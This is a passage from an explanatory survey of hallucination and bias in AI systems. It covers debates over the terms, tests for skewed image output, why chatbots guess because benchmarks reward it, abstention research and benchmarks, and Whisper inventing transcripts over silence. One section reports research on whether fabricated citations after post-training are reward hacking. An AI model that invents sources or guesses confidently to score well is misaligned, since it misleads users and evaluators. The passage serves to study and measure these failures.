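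Kasaei and Rohban could reply that the problem is filling the gap the same way every time. Hutchinson and colleagues share part of this concern. They warn that filling in details can perpetuate stereotypes, and they discuss giving the user a set of diverse pictures. But a tester has to compare many pictures to find repetition, so repetition can't make one picture of a male doctor a hallucination. It seems better to keep the word "hallucination" for pictures that conflict with the prompt or the facts, and to treat a repeated, unrequested choice about people as a possible skewed depiction.

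Two recent systems handle details missing from a prompt differently. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant can ask the user about them before it makes the picture, and it fills in whatever is still open with the most likely choice. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the model is meant to imagine specifics, as long as it states a reason for them. Both rules allow stereotypes. If a prompt doesn't specify a nurse's gender, the first system may choose a woman as the most likely option, and the second may do the same and give the reason that most nurses are women.

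### The dispute over the word

Around 2000, before "hallucination" became a criticism, computer vision researchers used the word for adding plausible detail to a low-resolution image, which was the purpose of their software. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) collected 333 definitions of the term from fourteen databases and found no consistent one.

Some critics object to the comparison with illness. Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo consider "hallucination" imprecise and potentially stigmatising, according to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, and prefer specific labels such as "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization". As Maleki and colleagues summarise the objection, AI has no senses to misperceive with, and the word links software faults to mental illness, particularly schizophrenia. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023),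 in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, also worry about stigma and suggest "AI misinformation" instead.

Others want a better metaphor. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a precise one can improve understanding of these systems. In psychiatry, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with an invented story, without intending to deceive. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, think this term suits chatbots, while "hallucination" better fits speech recognition, where a system receives a signal and produces words that aren't in it. They exclude errors that a chatbot picked up from its training data, because it is then merely misinformed. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) discusses a blunter proposal, "bullshit", whose supporters stress that models don't assess whether their output is true. Gunkel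 and Coghlan reply that "bullshit" is just as human a metaphor, and that "hallucination" and "confabulation" are more apt.

Replacing "hallucination" with another word doesn't guarantee a clearer meaning. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that persist however one asks. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* reports that Farquhar and colleagues use it for errors that change arbitrarily when the same input is run again. A model that names Murakami every time is confabulating in the first sense but not in the second. Liu and colleagues are probably right that "hallucination" is too entrenched to replace. Stating the reference prevents more confusion than changing the name.

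### Three kinds of bias

"Bias" also covers several different faults, and each needs its own test.

Unequal accuracy means that a system makes more errors for some groups of users than for others. To measure it, a tester needs correct answers or transcripts for every group. The error rate for each group is more informative than the ratio between rates. A speech recogniser that gets 4% of words wrong for one group and 12% for another has the same ratio as one with rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, but few users would notice the difference in the second case.

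Unequal treatment means that the same request gets a different answer because of who seems to be asking. To check for it, a tester keeps the request fixed and changes only a cue, such as the user's name or voice. Both answers can be reasonable. For example, a chatbot might suggest nursing to Emily and medicine to James. Because chatbot answers are partly random, the tester has to repeat each request many times to be sure that the cue caused the difference. Some differences are justified, such as when a user's pregnancy changes which drugs are safe.

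Skewed depiction is output that shows people in stereotyped or unrepresentative ways. It can occur in a chatbot's stories as well as in pictures, and it affects the people portrayed whether or not they use the system.

These kinds of bias roughly correspond to the quality-of-service, allocative and representational harms in Shelby and colleagues' scheme, but they describe the output rather than the harm it causes. A product can have one kind without the others. For example, a voice assistant could transcribe every accent equally well and still give people different advice depending on their voice.

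### Skew compared with what?

To call a set of pictures skewed, a tester has to say what an unskewed set would look like. Suppose there is an occupation called tide surveyor, and a generator makes 100 pictures for the prompt "a tide surveyor at work". Thirty show women and seventy show men. Women make up 20% of the people in the occupation and 30% of the tide surveyors in the generator's training pictures.

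| Baseline | Women expected in 100 pictures | Women in the pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 30 | 20 too few |
| Real workforce | 20 | 30 | 10 too many |
| Training data | 30 | 30 | No skew |

The same pictures underrepresent women, overrepresent them or show no skew at all, depending on the baseline.

The case for equal shares is that the prompt gives no reason to prefer either sex. Equal shares are simple to apply to two groups but awkward for ethnicity or age, because the target depends on how many categories the tester uses. With four ethnic groups, each should make up 25% of the pictures, but splitting one group in two lowers the target for every group to 20%.

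The real workforce is a natural standard for realistic pictures, but it differs between countries and changes over time. If 45% of tide surveyors in a neighbouring country are women, the same pictures show too many women in one country and too few in the other. A workforce may also be 80% male because employers used to turn women away, and a generator that matches it will keep presenting that imbalance as normal.

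Comparing a generator's output with its training data shows only whether the generator has amplified a skew that was already there. If women made up 40% of the people in the training pictures but 30% of those in the generated ones, that would indicate amplification. A generator that copies a very skewed collection without adding to the skew passes this test. Outsiders can rarely run it because they would need access to the training data.

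The number of pictures matters too. If a generator's true rate were 20%, chance would produce 30 or more women in 100 pictures only about 1% of the time. With three women in ten pictures, a tester couldn't rule out any of the three baselines. Counts also don't measure how people are portrayed. For example, all thirty women might be holding the equipment while a man takes the measurements.

One way to measure bias without population figures is to compare each picture with a known stereotype and its opposite. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, did this for Qwen-Image and found the stereotype in 52% of pictures from neutral prompts and the opposite in 5%. From 4,705 scenes, they had deliberately kept 1,831 in which the generator leaned towards the stereotype, so the 52% doesn't apply to ordinary prompts. The method also requires agreement on what the stereotypes are, and human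 raters recognised the association as a real stereotype in 76% of their judgements.

### Cases that are both

Many failures are hallucination or bias but not both. The unbent laser beam is a hallucination that has nothing to do with social groups. The pictures of tide surveyors may be biased as a set, even though no single picture contradicts its prompt.

Hallucination and bias overlap when a stereotype replaces something in the input. Asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture that Dai and colleagues sampled. Each picture is a faithfulness error because it contradicts an explicit request, and the errors favour the stereotype. In scenes where the generator's default was strongest, it followed 97% of requests that agreed with the stereotype and 54% of those that contradicted it. Translating the Hungarian sentence as "He is a doctor" is a similar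 case in text, because the stereotype adds a gender that the original doesn't specify.

De Boer and colleagues note that some of the passages Whisper invents when transcribing speech contain stereotypes about groups, including made-up names and offensive references. A reader of the transcript may wrongly attribute these passages to the speaker. If a recogniser invents more text for some groups of speakers than for others, that also counts as unequal accuracy.

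A generated picture that shows a hospital's first nurses as all young white women is both a hallucination and biased if the real staff included men or Black women. If, according to the records, the nurses were all young white women, the picture is accurate in this respect, and a prompt rewriter that added men for balance would introduce a factual error.

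## Why chatbots give false answers, and how often

When asked for the birthday of a little-known person, chatbots often give an exact date, which is usually wrong. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation has two parts. The first is a mathematical result showing that a pretrained model will make some errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. The second is an argument that developers then judge models by tests that reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument and added experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. The mathematics is solid within its assumptions, but the evidence on incentives is more mixed.

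### From judging statements to producing them

The proof compares two tasks, the first of which is producing text. It divides all the plausible texts a model might produce into valid texts V, which include "I don't know", and errors E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to texts in E.

The second task is a yes-or-no quiz, "Is it valid?" Half of the items come from the training data, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every text a probability. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the model's answer counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". If err_quiz is the share of items it gets wrong, then

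err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures how poorly the model is calibrated. It compares the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold with the share of the training distribution those texts make up.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the quiz:

- The model can accept an error. Each possible error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model accepts only those it would produce with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
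- The model can reject a valid text. Say that the texts it rejects make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the quiz. If δ is zero, the model also gives 30% of its own probability to texts below the threshold. Valid texts can take up very little of this, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% goes to errors.

A birthday illustrates the bound. For one person, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A model that has never seen the date and spreads its probability evenly over the year gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the quiz wrong. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 ≈ 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

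The theorem allows for a model that never hallucinates, as long as the model is badly calibrated, as measured by δ. For example, a model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. It gives a probability of 1 to a response that never follows the question in the training distribution, so δ is 1 and the lower bound on its error rate drops below zero.

Pretraining tends to work against that, because if the texts above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, scaling it up or down would improve the fit to the training text. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

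### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most for arbitrary facts. A model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday from the rest of the text. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the quiz with the singleton rate (sr), which could in principle be counted. It is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

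The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear only once in a model's training data can be used to estimate how many questions will be about facts it has never seen, where it has to guess.

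The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, has several correction terms:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7% with a million training examples and 18.0% with 100 million. So "at least 20%" is a good approximation only for very large training sets.

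In line with the theory, chatbots rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between the singleton rate, calibration and hallucination.

Rarity in the training data explains invented references less well. Authors publicise their work on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, which means few publications should appear only once in the data, yet made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself is the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They explain errors in counting letters in a similar way. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it receives as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in steps, spelled the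 word out and counted one. The theory doesn't predict how common such errors will be, and mistakes in real training text cause further errors.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

All this concerns the model after pretraining alone. Post-training could teach it to abstain instead of guessing, and to some extent it does. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks reward guessing, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

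Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 30 points more than an otherwise identical model that abstains, and gives about 70 false answers.

If a wrong answer loses L points and a guess has probability p of being right, the guess's expected score is p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

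| Cost of a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above | Expected score of a guess at 30% | Better choice at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | Guess |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.125 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | Abstain |

As the second row shows, a small penalty doesn't remove the incentive to guess. At 30% confidence, abstaining is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.43 points.

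Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so an honest "I don't know" could well score lower than a hallucination.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

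Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks state their scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers lose no points and hold back when they lose many. They tested whether this would reward a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. With no rule stated, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four frontier models tested. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 61%, although its wrong answers also fell, from about 28% of questions to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. With the rule stated, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

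The same experiment shows a limit of the proposal. When models lost 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, and the question explained this rule, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. Telling a model the penalty evidently doesn't make it good at judging its own chances of being right. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question.

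### Can a model tell when it doesn't know?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, think the whole account looks in the wrong place. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, learns which tokens go together and has no access to the world that the tokens describe.
2. It has to produce a continuation, and has no mechanism for withholding one.
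3. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, which is different from knowing or not knowing a fact.
4. Where the training text is sparse, it therefore fills the gap with something that sounds right, and can't notice that it is doing so.
5. Rewards can change the style of its answers but can't supply the missing knowledge of its own limits.

The Licensing Oracle checks each claim a model makes against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. Its developers conclude that only a component outside the model can stop hallucination, and they report that theirs blocked every false answer in their tests.

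The first step is largely right for a model without search, and Kalai and colleagues would accept that pretraining alone produces errors. The second step proves less than it seems to, because "I don't know" is also a continuation, and GPT-5-mini produced something like it on most of SimpleQA. The oracle's success shows that an outside check can work, at least for claims its store of facts covers, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

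That leaves the claim that a model has no internal sign of its own ignorance, which researchers can test. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, just before each model wrote the first token of its response. Among the possible first tokens, they compared the best-scoring one that would begin an answer with the best-scoring one that would begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure":

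Δ = (score of best answering token) − (score of best abstaining token)

If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The questions came from three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable ones. Some unanswerable questions have no definite answer, and others come with a passage that lacks the necessary information. When an answerable question was compared with an unanswerable one, Δ was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. So the models carried some information about whether a question could be answered, but they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

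Nguyen and colleagues found that a median of 5% of the parts of each network affect whether it answers or abstains. The parts that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers, and their effect builds up. Those that favour abstaining tend to act late, and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

Strengthening the late parts by up to three times cut false answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. A small classifier that used the signals from all of these parts did better, making the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the models alone and reducing needless abstentions to 12.7%.

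This is good evidence against the strong version of Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim. They could reply that the signal is only another pattern in text, perhaps in the wording of unanswerable questions. Even if so, a pattern that separates answerable from unanswerable questions is still useful for deciding when to abstain. A bigger limitation is that Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. For example, a question about a stranger's birthday has an answer, but its wording doesn't indicate whether the model has learned it.

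### Does the reward cause the guessing?

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best policy under right-or-wrong grading. That doesn't prove that such grading causes chatbots to guess, and later work has tried to test whether it does.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared models before and after post-training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. A made-up reference could be an example, because it looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't check. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve saved versions of open models from different stages of training. A third of the questions called for well-known sources, a third for obscure but real ones, and a third for sources that don't exist.

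Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a gap of 47.8 percentage points between their responses to the same request. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the effect of asking for citations.

Reward hacking would produce these results, but ordinary instruction-following could also explain them. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model told to cite sources when it knows none will invent them. Naboulsi had preregistered a prediction that the rise would be steepest where the pressure to fabricate was greatest, but it failed. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because proving it would require changing the reward during training.

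Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) did change the reward in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, although for short factual answers rather than citations. In an early round, they trained some copies of Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, with right-or-wrong rewards and others with a penalty for errors. They then scored both groups on new questions, again with a penalty for errors. The copies trained with the penalty scored higher by 0.17 points per question on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and by 0.31 points on NQ-Open, a second set. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument, since the reward changed how the model behaved. But the copies trained with the penalty had an advantage because the test used the same kind of scoring as their training, and commercial chatbots go through far more varied training.

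Getting a model to abstain on the right questions was harder. In the main round, the penalty depended on a stated confidence threshold. At 85%, for example, a right answer earned 0.15 points and a wrong one lost 0.85. The original model, which was only told the threshold, answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. The best of the four trained variants answered 28% and got 22% of those wrong, but the differences between variants were too unstable across training runs to show which features of the training had helped.

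Training a separate checker without changing the model worked better than using a simpler filter based on the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true.

| Method | Set of questions | Share answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | TriviaQA | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained checker | TriviaQA | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Simple filter | NQ-Open | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained checker | NQ-Open | 9.5% | 43.0% |

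On TriviaQA, the checker let through more answers and fewer errors than the filter. On NQ-Open, which Terven and colleagues had not trained it on, the checker still beat the filter on average but scored slightly below a system that always abstains. A checker that works on one kind of question may therefore need new training for another, which matters for a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

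### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

Some benchmarks now score abstention. One of the broadest is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A program generated them from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were easy or ambiguous. Models can't search the web, and the instructions tell them that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Another language model then grades each response as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Three measures follow from these counts:

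Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model that declines to answer every question gets 0. In November 2025, a score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested.

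The hallucination rate excludes the questions a model got right and measures the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly. In the 2025 results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had a lower accuracy of 36%, but it had the best index, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dates from October 2026 and drops questions that had become too easy, has Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67, now called the net score. The hallucination rate follows from these two figures:

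1. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model answered about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions incorrectly.
2. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 100 − 79 = 21% of them.
3. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

The most accurate model on the list thus gives a false answer more than half the time when it doesn't give the right one. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

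That doesn't make Claude Fable 5.2 unreliable overall. Only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong (12 out of 91, ignoring partly correct ones). A model with 20% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate would also give 12 wrong answers per 100 questions (15% of the 80 it didn't get right), but it would get 59 fewer right. A low hallucination rate can simply mean that a model abstains a lot. LFM3-1.7B, which ranks third on this measure at 8%, is so small that it probably stores far fewer facts than the leaders. Someone who can check answers might prefer the more accurate model, while a program that sends unanswered questions to a search engine might work better with one that abstains when it lacks the answer.

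### Why error rates differ so much

Published rates of false answers run from a few per cent to over 90%, and much of the spread comes from what testers count. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini gave one set of SimpleQA answers each, but those answers yield three quite different rates:

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 21% | 77% |
| Questions without a correct answer | 25% | 97% |
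| Answers given | 57% | 79% |

GPT-5-mini does better in each row, but its lead shrinks from 56 percentage points to 22. The first row is useful for estimating how many false statements a model will produce over a day of questions. The last is closer to what a user needs when deciding whether to trust an answer they have just received.

The choice of questions affects measured error rates at least as much. AA-Omniscience excludes easy questions by design, so its rates would overstate the errors in everyday chats about well-known subjects. A third of Naboulsi's questions had no correct source to cite, so any citation given for them was false.

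Access to sources also affects how often chatbots give false answers, though perhaps less than one might hope. AA-Omniscience tests only what a model has stored in its weights, while many chatbots can look things up. Naboulsi cites earlier findings that commercial legal research tools, which search a database of cases before they answer, had error rates of 17% to 33%. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

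Grading can also introduce errors. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched a listed answer after both were converted to a standard format. A person then reviewed 150 responses, with labels suggested by ChatGPT, and found that 40 marked as errors were correct. The responses were not a representative sample, so the true share of such mistakes is unknown, but error rates based on exact matching are probably too high. The checker's advantage on TriviaQA remained after the corrections.

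## Invented words and weaker answers in voice assistants

When nobody has spoken, a speech recogniser should return an empty transcript, its closest equivalent to a chatbot's "I don't know". OpenAI's Whisper often returns words instead. It may transcribe jackhammer noise as "thank you", and in a voice assistant that passes the transcript to an LLM, the LLM would then reply to something the user never said.

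### Why Whisper writes over silence

In Whisper, an encoder turns the sound into numbers, and a decoder writes the transcript from them token by token, as a chatbot's LLM does. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, describes the decoder as a language model that falls back on its knowledge of text when the sound gives it little evidence. A simplified formula shows the effect:

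P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor on the right measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how common the words are. Whisper doesn't calculate the two separately, but it behaves similarly. With clear speech, the first factor rules out almost everything except what the speaker said. When the sound is a humming refrigerator, no sentence fits much better than any other, so Whisper outputs a common phrase.

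The best transcript of a refrigerator's hum would be empty, but Whisper's training makes it less likely to produce one. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that nobody checked the internet recordings used in training by hand, so stretches of silence, noise or music may have come with arbitrary text. Whisper often invents "Thank you for watching", a line typical of subtitles at the end of a video.

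As a safeguard against invented text, Whisper estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech. The standard software discards the text if this probability is above 0.6 and the model's confidence in the words is low. According to Aparin and colleagues, invented text often gets past this filter because the model assigns high confidence to the words and a low probability of no speech to the segment.

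### From 1% of recordings to nearly all of them

The best-known measurement is now dated. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings of English speakers in the US through Whisper in April and May 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others formed a comparison group. In 187 recordings (1.4%), Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said, usually after an accurate transcript of the real words. When one person said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a description of combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl.

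Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a link to a website. The overall rate of 1.4% is probably too low, because Koenecke and colleagues looked for text that changed between two runs and would have missed any inventions that were the same in both. The rate was higher for people with aphasia (1.7%) than for the comparison group (1.2%). Their recordings also had more time without speech (41% against 15%), which fits the explanation based on weak evidence.

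None of five other companies' services invented comparable text for the 187 recordings. But Koenecke and colleagues had picked these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favored the other services, which may have failed on different recordings.

In December 2023, after an update, Whisper still invented text for 12 of the 187 recordings. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which describes a retrained version, reports no harmful inventions on the same set but repetitive loops on 10 recordings. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) published an Associated Press report in which more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers said Whisper was prone to making up text.

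Zolkepli's tests suggest a much larger problem, at least for the versions of Whisper that developers download and run themselves. On 42 clips of room noise, the version called large-v3 wrote words for 26 (61.9%). For the other 16 it wrote something without words, such as a single full stop, so it produced some output for 100% of the clips. A stray full stop would hardly matter in a medical note, but software that treats any output as a sign of speech would mistake it for speech. Each clip is worth 2.4 percentage points, so small differences between models on this test mean little. On the larger, more reliable sets, large-v3 wrote words for 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds.

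Koenecke and colleagues' 1.4% is consistent with these rates because their recordings all contained speech. Zolkepli also searched existing collections for clips on which large-v3 looped or wrote words where a separate program detected no voice. This happened on 54.7% of clips in AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube audio, but on only 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but cuts its clips to the speech. Audio from a voice assistant that starts recording only when someone talks should resemble GigaSpeech, while audio from one that leaves the microphone open in a noisy kitchen will be closer to AudioSet.

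Whisper's tendency to invent words may also spread to other recognisers. Developers often train smaller or newer recognisers on transcripts that Whisper produced, after filtering out the invented ones. Zolkepli argues that filtering doesn't remove the fault, because the new recogniser is rarely trained on recordings whose correct transcript is empty. The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli didn't test recognisers trained this way.

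### Quiet models that delete real speech

One remedy is to train the model on recordings without speech and reward an empty transcript. Mesolitica, a Malaysian developer, included such recordings when it adapted turbo, a smaller version of Whisper, to Malay. The adapted model wrote words for 9.3% of Zolkepli's clips of other sounds, compared with 80.7% for turbo. But when speakers actually said phrases that Whisper tends to invent, it recovered 41.1% of them, compared with 68.0% for turbo. It also produced nothing for 58.0% of clips in which a speaker repeated a word or phrase.

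Zolkepli compared three OpenAI models and two Malay ones. The models that wrote less over noise tended to recover fewer real phrases, but with only five models, the correlation of 0.63 could easily be chance. The Malay models are also a poor test of this trade-off, because the spoken phrases covered 83 languages and training on Malay had made the models worse at most of the others. They may have missed some phrases for that reason rather than because of a general tendency to write less.

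Zolkepli's own training experiment is better evidence. Zolkepli trained two copies of large-v3 at each of 33 settings. One copy learned mostly from recordings without speech. The other had the same material plus 22,845 clips in which a synthetic voice said typical invented phrases, such as "thank you for watching", with the correct transcript attached. The added clips were meant to teach the model when to write these phrases, not just to avoid them.

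| Model | Words written over real recordings without speech | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% |
| Malay version of turbo | 8.5% | 41.1% |
| large-v3, trained mostly on non-speech | 15.0% | 51.1% |
| The same training plus spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% |

The last two rows come from the setting that Zolkepli considers best. Adding the spoken phrases there made the model recover many more of them, but also made it write more over noise. This was one of two exceptions among the 33 pairs. In the other 31, the copy with spoken phrases wrote less over noise, and in 32 of the 33 it recovered more phrases. In both exceptions, training mostly on non-speech had made the model write very little and transcribe much worse.

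No one has completely avoided the trade-off, though it is not inevitable. The best model wrote words for only one of the 42 silent clips, but for almost half of the real recordings without speech. Across 58 languages, its average character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, rose from 0.305 to 0.398. The gain in recovered phrases may also overstate the benefit for human speakers, because the test used the same kind of synthetic speech as the training.

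Filtering the transcript afterwards runs into a similar problem. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes a "Bag of Hallucinations", a list of commonly invented phrases that software can delete from transcripts. When Zolkepli merged this with other lists, 53.6% of large-v3's output for voice-free recordings exactly matched a listed phrase, so a filter would have missed almost half. About a fifth of its output for recordings with speech also matched, so the filter could also delete things people really said, such as "thank you".

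### Corrections inside the model

Two groups have tried to suppress the inventions while Whisper runs, without retraining it. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, worked on the decoder. They took recordings without speech and compared the decoder's internal numbers when it invented text with those when it correctly wrote nothing. From the differences, they calculated a few directions associated with invention. During transcription, they then subtract the part of the decoder's state h that lies along these directions:

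h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

B contains the directions to remove, and α sets the strength of the removal. If the state were the two numbers (3, 4) and the direction were (1, 0), full strength (α = 1) would leave (0, 4). The correction raises Whisper's estimate of the probability that nobody is speaking, so the built-in filter rejects more invented text. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested two forms: one corrects every input, and the "gated" form corrects an input only when Whisper's estimate already suggests silence. Averaged over three sizes of Whisper and three sets of sounds, the share of recordings with invented text fell from 31.31% to 2.44% with the first form and 3.74% with the gated form.

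Aparin and colleagues changed the encoder instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the encoder's numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. This makes it easier to find the entries associated with invented text. Adjusting ten of them in each of two layers of large-v3 reduced the share of non-speech recordings that produced invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%.

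Both papers report results for large-v3 on the same collections of city noises and clear English audiobooks. Aparin and colleagues also quote figures for Calm-Whisper, an earlier version whose developers retrained the parts of the decoder most responsible for invented words.

| Correction | Part changed | Invented text over city noise, before and after | Word error rate on clear English, before and after |
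|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction on every input | Decoder | 76.1% → 0.9% | 4.1% → 13.0% |
| Gated subtraction | Decoder | 76.1% → 2.7% | 4.1% → 6.2% |
| Adjusting ten entries in two layers | Encoder | 96.0% → 19.9% | 2.1% → 3.7% |
| Calm-Whisper | Decoder | 96.0% → 15.5% | 2.1% → 2.2% |

Each correction made transcripts of real speech worse, though Calm-Whisper did so only slightly. Applying the subtraction to every input made Whisper reject 10.5% of the clear English recordings as silence. The encoder method harmed Chinese transcripts most, raising the character error rate on one test from 9.3% to 59.9%. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder had not been trained on any Chinese speech.

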